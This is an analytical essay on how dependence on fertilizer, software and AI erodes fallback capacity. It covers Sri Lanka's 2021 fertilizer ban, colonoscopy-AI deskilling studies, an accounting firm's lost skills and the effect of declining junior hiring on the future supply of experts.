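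The ban also covered pesticides. Importers could still bring in organic fertilizer and a few other products, and the government announced the arrival of 30,000 tonnes of Lithuanian potassium chloride, which it described as organic. On 31 July the government replaced the import ban on chemical fertilizer with a licence requirement, but at first it issued no licences. *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2023) used customs records to compare banned products with those that remained legal, and found that four months after the ban began, it had cut imports of the banned fertilizers by more than 99%. The government lifted the restrictions on 24 November, seven months after announcing the ban.

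Organic fertilizer could not replace the synthetic fertilizer. Matching the nitrogen in 100 kilograms of urea takes about 2.4 tonnes of good compost, which takes up about fifty times the space. Many farmers started making their own compost, but 95% of them fell short of the recommended minimum of 5 tonnes per hectare, according to a survey cited by Drechsel and colleagues. Some suppliers sold reservoir mud as fertilizer. The authorities rejected a 99,000-tonne order of seaweed fertilizer from China because they feared it contained harmful microbes.

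Sri Lankan farmers sow their main rice crop in September and harvest it by March. The ban therefore left them about four months to find another source of nitrogen, and they had already planted the crop by the time the government relented. The main-season yield fell from about 4,500 kilograms per hectare in 2020 to less than 3,000 in 2022, over 30% below the average of the previous nine years. Satellite estimates showed a similar fall. Ghose and her co-authors report that the area under rice did not change and that the weather could not explain the decline. The 20% fall in rice production cited in press reports such as The Business Standard's *In Sri Lanka, organic farming went catastrophically wrong* covers only the first six months, before the main harvest.

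Sri Lanka had been growing almost all its own rice. Its rice imports rose from 15,770 tonnes in 2020 to 147,091 tonnes in 2021, according to Global Press Journal, and more than 90% of the 2021 total arrived in November and December.

The evidence on tea is weaker. Eurofresh Distribution's *Sri Lanka’s tragic organic farming experiment*, a trade press article, says that tea production dropped by 18%. Ghose and colleagues studied agricultural exporters in general and found that the ban cut the exports of the firms most dependent on fertilizer by 33% relative to other firms. Pressure from tea and other plantation owners helped persuade the government to reverse the ban.

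The fertilizer ban may not account for the whole loss, because pesticides were banned too. Pesticide prices rose by 67%, and roughly three-quarters of 483 farmers surveyed reported more insects, disease and weeds. Drechsel and colleagues found no good data on how much the pesticide ban reduced yields. When Ghose and colleagues modelled the fertilizer ban alone, no crop's yield fell by more than 14.3%, less than half the observed decline in rice. The pesticide ban could explain part of the difference. The model may also understate the harm, because it represents the fertilizer ban as a price rise, whereas many farmers could not get any fertilizer.

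### The ban and the currency crisis

Sri Lanka was running out of foreign currency when it imposed the ban. The pandemic had stopped most tourism, and the country was spending about $400 million a year on fertilizer imports. Ghose and colleagues consider the currency shortage the most pressing reason for the ban, although the government cited health.

The currency crisis also prolonged the shortage. After the government lifted the ban, importers could not provide the bank guarantees that foreign sellers required. World fertilizer prices reached record levels, and the rupee lost nearly 45% of its value against the dollar during 2022. It is unclear how much of the shortage later that year was due to the ban.

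The main rice harvest of 2021–22 is better evidence of the ban's own effect. Farmers sowed that crop while the ban was in force, and the central bank did not devalue the rupee until March 2022, when the harvest was ending. Imports of the banned fertilizers also fell far more than imports of products that remained legal, whereas a general shortage of foreign currency should have reduced both. Even so, a government this short of dollars might have cut fertilizer imports without a ban.

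According to the model, the ban did not save foreign currency, because it reduced agricultural exports by $137.7 million and spending on fertilizer imports by only $11.5 million. Drechsel and colleagues calculate that replacing the missing nitrogen for rice with organic seaweed fertilizer imported from China would have cost $272 million a year, compared with $114 million for all the urea that rice normally needed.

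In the model, the average loss was equivalent to 1.5% of income, and the loss to farmers was 4% to 8%. The average is low because Sri Lankans could import food and many worked outside farming. The standard formula for the effect of losing an essential input also depends on how easily people can replace it. The Sri Lankan economy shrank by more than 7% in 2022, so the ban probably worsened the crisis without being its main cause.

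### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

A much larger disruption began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped. About a third of the world's seaborne fertilizer had passed through the strait. At the end of October, the Middle East's fertilizer exports were down by 70%, according to *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (Rahman, 2026).

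Urea rose from about $465 a tonne before the war to $720 in mid-April, but fell to about $430 by November, according to The National's *Fertiglobe boosts UAE exports to 95% of production* (2026). World exports of nitrogen fertilizer fell by only about 9% in the first half of the year because China, the United States and others sold more, according to figures relayed by the Iranian news agency ABNA in *La crise mondiale des engrais s’aggrave*. The timing also helped, because most American farmers already had enough fertilizer for spring planting, as the International Food Policy Research Institute explains in *Iran war*. In October the FAO forecast the second-largest cereal harvest on record for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026).

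Most importers coped by switching suppliers, not by farming without synthetic nitrogen, but some countries could not switch easily. Four of Bangladesh's five urea plants had been shut since March for lack of imported gas, and a sack of urea in Egypt cost more than five times its pre-war price, according to EnterpriseAM's *Stranded fertilizer and costly diesel could cut global harvests in 2027* (2026). In November a senior UN official, Jorge Moreira da Silva, warned that 45 million people could face acute food insecurity if farmers kept missing planting seasons (Villalobos and Pollard, *UN official urges Iran, US to let fertilisers through Hormuz Strait*). He named Sri Lanka among the affected countries. The effect on harvests may not be clear until 2027.

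Europe has factories that could make up some of the shortfall, but about 35% of its ammonia capacity was idle in November. The chief executive of Fertiglobe, a large exporter based in the Gulf, told The National that European plants would spend about $1,000 to make a tonne of ammonia that sold for $750. Working fallback capacity can go unused when running it loses money.

### Reducing fertilizer use gradually

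European countries have cut their use of nitrogen over decades without losing their harvests. The European Union's 1991 Nitrates Directive protects water from farm pollution by limiting how much manure farmers can spread in vulnerable areas. Denmark went further and gave each farm a nitrogen quota. Danish farmers roughly halved their use of synthetic nitrogen between 1990 and the mid-2000s, mainly by wasting less and making better use of manure, and crop yields held up. But the protein content of their grain fell, and Denmark relaxed the quotas in 2016. Denmark also has an unusual amount of manure from pigs raised partly on imported feed, so a country with fewer animals would find the same cut harder.

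Sri Lanka would have struggled even with a slower transition. Drechsel and colleagues modelled one that ran from 2021 to 2025, with heavy investment in collecting household waste, manure and sewage sludge. Their cost figures imply that these sources could have replaced about half of the urea nitrogen that rice needs, up from about a sixth with the sources available in 2021. No nitrogen from these sources would have been left for tea, coconut or rubber. Bhutan set out to make its farming entirely organic and had not succeeded after nearly twenty years.

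Global projections also suggest that reducing the need for synthetic nitrogen is much easier than eliminating it. Erisman and colleagues assumed that farmers could use nitrogen 50% more efficiently by 2100, which would let them grow the same amount of food with a third less nitrogen. The group still expected total demand for nitrogen to rise, because there would be more people to feed and more demand for meat and biofuels.

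The time available matters because crops need nitrogen every year. Farmers can miss a year of potash or phosphate, but "you can't skip a season of nitrogen", the fund manager Dawid Heyl said in Ya Libnan's *It’s not just oil and gas* (2026). How long farmers can go without a delivery therefore depends on the time of year. A farmer who has just fertilized a crop can wait months, while one who is about to sow may have only weeks. A cut in fertilizer that a country could manage over decades can be disastrous if farmers have to make it in a single season. Sri Lanka's earlier policy had allowed ten years for a partial shift to organic farming.

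## Accountants, doctors and call centres after automation is removed

Office workers who lose a computer program may take months to discover everything it did for them, whereas Sri Lanka's farmers knew at once that they had lost their fertilizer. Researchers seldom see this happen because organisations rarely remove working automation and have little wish to publicise the result. The most detailed case comes from a team of accountants in Finland.

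### The accountants of AccComp

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) both studied accountants who lost a program for managing fixed assets. The papers almost certainly describe the same company, though the later one does not cite the earlier one and could be mistaken for a second case. Both call the company AccComp, give it nearly 1,000 employees and date the change of software to 2015. Both also report thirteen initial interviews from November 2016, and some of the accountants' remarks match almost word for word. AccComp had used the program for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years according to the 2023 paper. The later figure is probably better because that paper draws on more interviews.

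Fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars, lose value as they age, and a company spreads their cost over several years as depreciation. In Finland it may record one amount of depreciation in its accounts and another on its tax return, and an accountant has to carry the difference forward from year to year. If nobody does, the two sets of figures diverge and the error becomes hard to trace. AccComp did this work for its clients with a program that calculated the depreciation, kept up with changes in tax law and filled in a copy of the tax office's form. The program was conventional software that did not learn from data, but it took over work that depended on expertise.

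AccComp's senior managers dropped the program because they wanted one standard accounting system for the whole business, not because it had failed. Most of the accounts moved to the new vendor's system, but it had no function for fixed assets, so people went back to doing that work in spreadsheets. The accountants had a chance to ask for features beforehand, but they could not name everything the old program did. One accountant recalled that the people planning the change left out the function that allocated the depreciation differences, which they thought was a "luxury feature".

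Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences since the switch. One accountant admitted that the team had not known the program allocated them, or that anyone needed to. AccComp had to hire consultants from the program's maker to trace the errors and correct the reports.

The accountants relearned the work partly by reverse-engineering the old program. They could still open its records for long-standing clients, and they copied its forms into spreadsheets to see how it had reached each figure. They also studied tax law and wrote manuals for the cases they had solved, and the company made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving, though neither paper gives a date for full recovery. The service continued in the meantime, but with errors,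 consultants' fees and much more manual work. One accountant who had handled fixed assets as a sideline now spent most of her time on them.

AccComp was fortunate that the maker was still in business and willing to help. A company that lost an AI system because its supplier had collapsed or been banned by a government might have no one to ask for help.

### How complacency hid the loss

The accountants stopped paying attention because the program was so reliable. One insisted that "there was no danger", because the program worked. The program could display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. When the tax office sent a question, one accountant pasted in the program's suggested reply. Another didn't pay attention during training because the software already contained the rules. The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports throughout.

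AccComp's managers had partly foreseen the problem. They made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but they did not require the others to attend outside courses and never tested what anyone knew. The team was working faster and the tax office had fewer questions, so there was no obvious business case for spending more on training. The accountant with the most up-to-date knowledge disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards.

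Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as two vicious circles. In the first, individual accountants who rely on the program pay less attention, so their skills weaken, which makes manual work harder and the program more attractive. In the second, good results make the company's managers less inclined to insist on training, which weakens those skills further. The program's explanations could have interrupted the first circle but may have strengthened it, because the accountants felt they could always look something up if they had to.

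Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and the researchers relied on their recollections and had no tests of their skill from before or after. At least one of the four had never done the work by hand before the program arrived, so the program had prevented her from learning the skill. The mismatched balance sheets are firmer evidence because clients and the tax office noticed them independently.

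### Polish endoscopists and AI

Doctors' skills are easier to measure. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look through the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

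Four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The study excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

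The unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. At face value, in about one patient in seventeen, the doctors missed an adenoma they would have found before they started using AI. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that overreliance on AI was probably part of the cause.

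The headline figure may overstate the harm to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancerous, was almost identical in the two periods. Doctors found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight after. However, advanced adenomas and cancers are rare, so a study of this size could easily miss a moderate change.

The main objection is that the researchers had no comparison group. All four clinics adopted the AI at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, other trends and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The later patients were younger, which would reduce the number of adenomas to find, but more of them were men, which would increase it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted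 for both and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. But they adjusted for age only by separating patients over and under 60, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautioned against blaming AI alone. A heavier workload is one plausible alternative explanation. The study counted 795 colonoscopies in the months before the AI arrived and 1,382 in the months after, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired.

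### The Norwegian trial

The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, so the study did not show what happens when a clinic gives it up. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The team counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a measure that does not need a laboratory to confirm that the growth is an adenoma.

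The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Three of them did worse after the removal than before AI, and three did better. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for which doctors performed the examinations in each phase, this group's final rate was about the same as its rate before AI.

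The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish one. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, which overlaps with the Polish interval of an 11% to 47% fall. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. Finally, AI never improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

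Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary, which would also reconcile the studies. A doctor used to the AI's markers may search the screen less actively on a day without them, then return to old habits once the markers are gone for good. An earlier experiment supports the first half of this explanation, since endoscopists moved their eyes over a shorter distance when AI was helping them. If the explanation is right, patients face the greatest risk during a brief outage or in the first weeks after a withdrawal.

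Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced. Both that study and the Norwegian trial lasted long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide some loss of skill. This matters most for the less experienced Norwegian doctors, who had been in the trial about 17 months longer by the last phase than in the first. Some of them also performed very few colonoscopies without AI at the end.

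Even on the Polish figures, the endoscopists remained far more capable without AI than the accountants did without their program. Endoscopists using AI still steer the camera, examine the bowel and decide what to remove, so they keep using most of their skills. AccComp's program did nearly the whole task for seven years. How much of the work a system takes over therefore probably matters at least as much as how advanced the system is.

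### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Some companies have publicly reversed decisions to replace customer-service staff with AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

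Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system to answer calls. The bank claimed the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, said it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant, and let the affected staff keep them.

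Neither company withdrew its AI system, although press reports presented both cases as retreats from AI. Klarna's assistant continued to handle most chats, and later in 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents. The cases show that a company can add people back alongside AI, but they give much less evidence about whether it could manage without the AI.

The skills were evidently still available. The bank changed its mind within weeks, so it could keep people who already knew the job. Klarna planned to recruit students and people in rural areas to work flexible hours from home, which suggests that it expected to train newcomers quickly. Call centres normally have high staff turnover, so they are used to hiring and training. But a company cannot hire people who already know its products and how it has settled unusual complaints unless it can find its former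 staff.

The supply of call-centre agents could shrink if many companies automate at the same time. Klarna's assistant took over work from agents employed by outsourcing firms that also served other clients. Klarna can hire those firms again as long as they survive, but if most of their clients turn to AI, they will close call centres and stop training people. The research company Gartner predicted in March 2025 that half of the organisations expecting to cut their customer-service workforce significantly because of AI would abandon those plans by 2027. If Gartner is right, the outsourcing firms will keep many of their clients for now.

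### AI debris

An organisation that removes an AI system does not automatically return to how it worked before. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title term for whatever remains and continues to affect decisions. The term covers lost skills, distorted records, routines still designed around the system, lasting damage to public trust, harm that nobody has put right, and confusion over who is responsible for putting it right.

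Records and routines can undermine a fallback even if the staff are competent. Suppose the housing benefit office turned off its AI system for wrongly marking lodgers as fraud risks. The old risk scores would still be in the files, and the office's procedures might still send anyone with a high score for investigation. Caseworkers could then repeat the system's mistakes by hand. But old records can also help staff recover their skills. AccComp's accountants used the old program's records to relearn their work.

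Frimpong calls lost skill "capability debris" and proposes testing for it by asking whether staff could competently do the original task today without the system. There is little evidence that they often could not. One of Frimpong's two main examples is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women, and nobody has published an account of how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards. The other is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, using a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Official inquiries documented the harm to families and to public trust, but Frimpong cites nothing from them about whether officials had lost the ability to judge a claim. The only study of a withdrawn system that Frimpong cites as evidence of lost skill is the 2018 paper on AccComp.

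Frimpong also sets out a procedure for withdrawing an AI system. The organisation would preserve the system's decision logs, check its records for distortion, assess whether staff had lost skills, and name someone responsible for repairs. Frimpong concedes that few organisations would do this voluntarily, because they would be recording evidence of their own failures. Regulators or large customers would have to require it and protect those who reported honestly. The procedure would also have come too late for AccComp, whose managers needed to know about the missing skills before they chose the new software.

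### Why the loss is invisible while the system works

A working system produces good results even if the people using it could no longer produce them themselves. AccComp's reports were correct for years, so neither its clients nor the tax office had reason to doubt its accountants. The accountants could not have warned anyone either, because they did not know about some of the tasks they had stopped doing. Jacob Sherson, who directs a research centre at Aarhus University, said in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM) that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight".

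The Polish study suggests that this is too pessimistic. It found signs of a decline within three months, while the AI was still in use, because the clinics turned the AI off on some days and recorded how the doctors performed. AccComp's program prepared all the reports, so there was no unassisted work to compare with the old standard. The company could have asked an accountant to prepare one client's report by hand each year and checked it against the program's version.

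Rinta-Kahila and colleagues propose watching for earlier signs, such as whether staff understand what the system is doing, check its results and keep up with the rules it applies. These signs are easier to observe than skill itself but less reliable than a test, because a veteran may still be able to do the work after they stop checking results, and a newcomer who checks every figure may never have done it alone.

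## Entry-level hiring and the supply of future experts

An expert who has let a skill slip can usually relearn it. Replacing an expert who has retired takes longer, because someone has to hire a beginner and train them through junior jobs and supervised practice (the training pipeline). Beginners usually start on routine work, which is also what employers most readily give to AI, so an employer that adopts AI has a reason to hire fewer beginners. The number of experts may not fall until years later, so hiring figures could give early warning that a fallback will disappear.

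### A workforce of 10,000 experts

Suppose a public service employs 10,000 experts. Each year 4% of them (400 people) leave, and 400 trainees who started six years earlier replace them. An AI system then takes over most of the work, and the service cuts its yearly trainee intake from 400 to 100. If the service lost the system, it would need 7,000 experts to do the work by hand.

For six years the number of experts does not change, because people who were already training continue to qualify. After that the service loses 4% of its experts a year and gains only 100. The number left *t* years after the cut, once *t* is at least 6, is

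2,500 + 7,500 × 0.96^(*t* − 6).

The workforce would stop shrinking at 2,500, when departures would have fallen to 100 a year. The table gives rounded figures for three policies.

| Years after the cut | Intake stays at 100 | Intake returns to 400 with the thirteenth class | Intake returns to 400 after 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 8,400 | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| 19 | 6,900 | 7,200 | 6,900 |
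| 25 | 6,000 | 7,800 | 6,000 |
| 33 | 5,000 | 8,400 | 7,100 |

The service falls below 7,000 experts about 19 years after the cut. Since training takes six years, intake has to recover by about year 13 to prevent this. The service still has more than 8,000 experts then, so a manager who looked only at headcount would see no reason to act. If the service went back to hiring 400 a year only once the shortage appeared, it would be short of experts for about 14 years.

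The example assumes that people leave at the same rate at every age, that every trainee qualifies, and that no experts come from elsewhere or return from retirement. The shortage would come sooner if many of the workforce were close to retirement, or if the remaining experts lost skill through lack of practice, as AccComp's accountants did. The service may also be unable to quadruple its intake in a single year, because by then it may have few people to teach the trainees and little manual work for them to practise on.

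A smaller cut might do no harm. The service needs only 280 new experts a year to maintain 7,000, so it could permanently reduce its intake by 30% without running short.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that employers have begun to hire fewer juniors comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations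 (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young people came from reduced hiring, since employers had not started dismissing them from exposed jobs at a higher rate. This resembles the early years of the worked example, when intake has dropped but the number of experts has not. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

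Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found something similar in US government records. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because employers hired fewer of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the difference between the most and least exposed fifths, from about 18 percentage points to 9. The adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms. Between 2022 and 2024 it showed a difference of 13 points, while the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey showed only 2. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial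 services, so the finding is more reliable for office work than for the whole economy.

In the worked example, a permanent 19% cut in intake would leave 324 trainees a year, enough to sustain about 8,100 experts. A cut of this size would therefore threaten the fallback only in a workforce with less spare capacity. But the gap, which was 15% in July 2025, is still growing. Because the total includes people hired in earlier years, the latest intakes have probably fallen by more than 19%.

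Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. The managers expected AI to reduce their firms' hiring over the next two years, more so for beginners than for experienced staff. The firms may not hire as their managers predicted.

### Remote work as another explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, attribute more of the fall in junior hiring to working from home than to AI. They collected 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI were largely those that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77. AI exposure and remote work each predicted a similar fall in the junior share of new hires when estimated separately. When they were estimated together, the effect of remote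 work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Remote work could plausibly have this effect because beginners are harder to supervise and teach from a distance. The timing also fits. Deming (2026) points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that when ChatGPT came out, the junior share of new hires in the four countries was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level.

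Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the payroll data show a different pattern. Young people's employment in exposed jobs surged relative to other jobs during the pandemic, returned to about its earlier level by November 2022, and then kept falling for more than three years. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. However, they had to define juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the job's seniority and the person's work history. The disagreement may come from the definitions or the data, and neither team has settled it.

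Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined American unemployment from June to August 2026 and found no significant rise among recent graduates relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. The result did not change when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Like Lambert and Schindler, they found some link with remote work. Average summer unemployment among recent graduates had ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

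This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but unemployment is a poor measure of whether graduates are being trained in their profession. A law graduate who works in a café counts as employed, although she is not learning to draft contracts.

The supply of experts depends more on how long the fall in entry-level hiring lasts than on what caused it. If employers don't hire beginners now, there will be fewer experts in fifteen years, whether the reason was remote work or AI. But the cause affects the remedy. Lambert and Schindler are fairly optimistic because they think managers can learn to train people who work from home. If AI has taken over the tasks that beginners used to practise on, employers have to find or invent other practice for them.

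### Whether beginners learn the work

Hiring figures include people who may never learn to do the job without AI. In the worked example, a class of 400 trainees of whom only 100 can work unaided would provide no more fallback capacity than a class of 100 who all can.

Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than with books and notes, and 127% higher with the hints. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, and did not realise that they had learned less. Pupils who had received hints did about as well as those who had used only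 books and notes.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports a smaller trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran for Anthropic. In it, 52 mostly junior programmers had to learn an unfamiliar code library, and half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group that had been given AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI system's work or take over from it. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

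The programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better in the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may just have been keener to learn.

Both experiments were short, and neither followed anyone through years of training. A study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found contrary evidence. As *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) explains, an AI assistant that suggested replies raised productivity, most of all among novices, and the researchers thought it worked partly by spreading the best agents' habits. During brief outages, agents who had been using the assistant still dealt with customers faster than they had before it arrived, which suggests that the gains did not depend entirely on having the tool available.

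These results are compatible because the agents had to read each suggestion and decide whether it suited the customer, while the pupils could copy an answer without understanding it. An AI system may help beginners learn if they still have to do the task, and prevent them from learning if it does the task for them. Support work also takes much less time to learn than programming.

### What a junior is worth to an employer

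Lambert and Schindler's paper includes a model of why firms hire beginners at all. A junior may cost more than they produce, but the firm gets a chance of an experienced worker later. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a junior to the firm is

*V*ⱼ = (*m* − *w* + *λV*ₛ) / (*r* + *λ* + *δ*).

Here *m* is what the junior adds to output in a year, after subtracting the senior time spent on supervision, and *w* is the junior's wage. *λ* is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, *V*ₛ is the value of a senior to the firm, *r* is the discount rate, and *δ* is the rate at which juniors leave.

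Suppose a senior is worth $200,000 to the firm, juniors take six years on average to become seniors, 10% of juniors leave each year, and the discount rate is 5%. A junior who costs $10,000 a year more than they produce is still worth about $74,000 to the firm. If AI lowers the value of the junior's work by $25,000 a year, hiring one loses the firm about $5,000, so it stops hiring. But if AI also makes seniors more productive, so that each is worth $300,000, a junior is worth about $47,000 and the firm hires again.

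Lambert and Schindler built the model to study remote work, which makes supervision harder and learning slower. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo reached a similar conclusion about AI in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025). In their account, apprentices do routine work for low wages in exchange for training. AI lowers the value of that work but can also raise the value of becoming an expert, so apprenticeships may survive in some trades and collapse in others.

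Enrique Ide (2025) modelled how automating beginners' tasks affects later generations. In his model, output rises immediately but the next generation is less skilled, which he roughly estimates would lower American growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points per year. He found that AI systems that share expert knowledge with novices could offset some of this loss, but might also give novices less reason to learn by doing. These models show how a firm's incentives could change, but the size of the effect in practice is still unknown.

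A firm will normally judge what a senior employee is worth while the AI system is running, which leaves out most of the value of a fallback. The employee's ability to work without the system becomes valuable only if the system goes away, and even then the firm gets only part of the benefit, as with backups to GPS. It gets none if a competitor has hired the employee away. Firms could therefore train enough people for ordinary business but too few to cope with a withdrawal.

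In a survey experiment, Rost and Stephany asked some managers about standardised junior tasks and others about junior tasks that need judgement. Managers asked about the tasks that need judgement were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Managers still want people with judgement, but many people acquire it by spending their first years on standardised tasks, so automating those tasks makes a shortage of experts harder to correct.

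### British submarine building before the Astute class

Britain interrupted its training pipeline for submarine builders in the 1990s. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness builds the Royal Navy's nuclear submarines, and the government ordered fewer of them as the Cold War ended. The yard began work on the last Vanguard-class submarine in 1993 and did not start another until HMS *Astute* in 2001. Its workforce shrank from about 13,000 to about 3,000 in the meantime.

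The Navy commissioned *Astute* in 2010, nearly five years later than planned, and the first three submarines of the class went more than £1 billion over budget. In *Learning from Experience* (2011), Schank and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, found that designers and builders had lost skills during the long gap before *Astute*. But they also blamed the Ministry of Defence for giving up much of its own technical oversight, and described the yard's trouble with new computer-aided design software, so the gap explains only part of the delay.

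Barrow recovered with help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder that sent experienced designers and managers. Electric Boat had them to spare because the United States had never stopped building submarines, and had ordered one in the 1990s partly to keep its shipyards in practice.

The yard's shortage appeared within a decade, sooner than in the worked example, because the yard lost experienced workers and recruits at the same time. An employer that stops hiring juniors but keeps its experts has more time to correct the mistake, but is also less likely to notice it.

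### When fewer juniors would not matter

A fall in junior hiring can be a false alarm about the supply of future experts, because some of it may only reverse an earlier surge. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs since its peak in 2020, and about 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom. The people hired during the boom are still gaining experience, and they will partly make up for smaller groups of new hires later.

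Juniors may also be training at new businesses, which ADP's records could miss because they contain few very small firms. Employers may instead be replacing beginners with experienced recruits. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that the number of workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell while the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 rose. A firm can keep hiring experts it didn't train only if other firms in the sector keep training them.

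Entry-level hiring matters less for work that people can learn quickly, such as customer service at Klarna. Better teaching could also shorten long training. If simulators and AI tutors had cut the six years of training in the worked example to three by the time the service needed more experts, the service could wait until about year 16 to restore its intake. The tutors would have to teach trainees to work without AI, which the ordinary chatbot failed to do for the pupils in Turkey.

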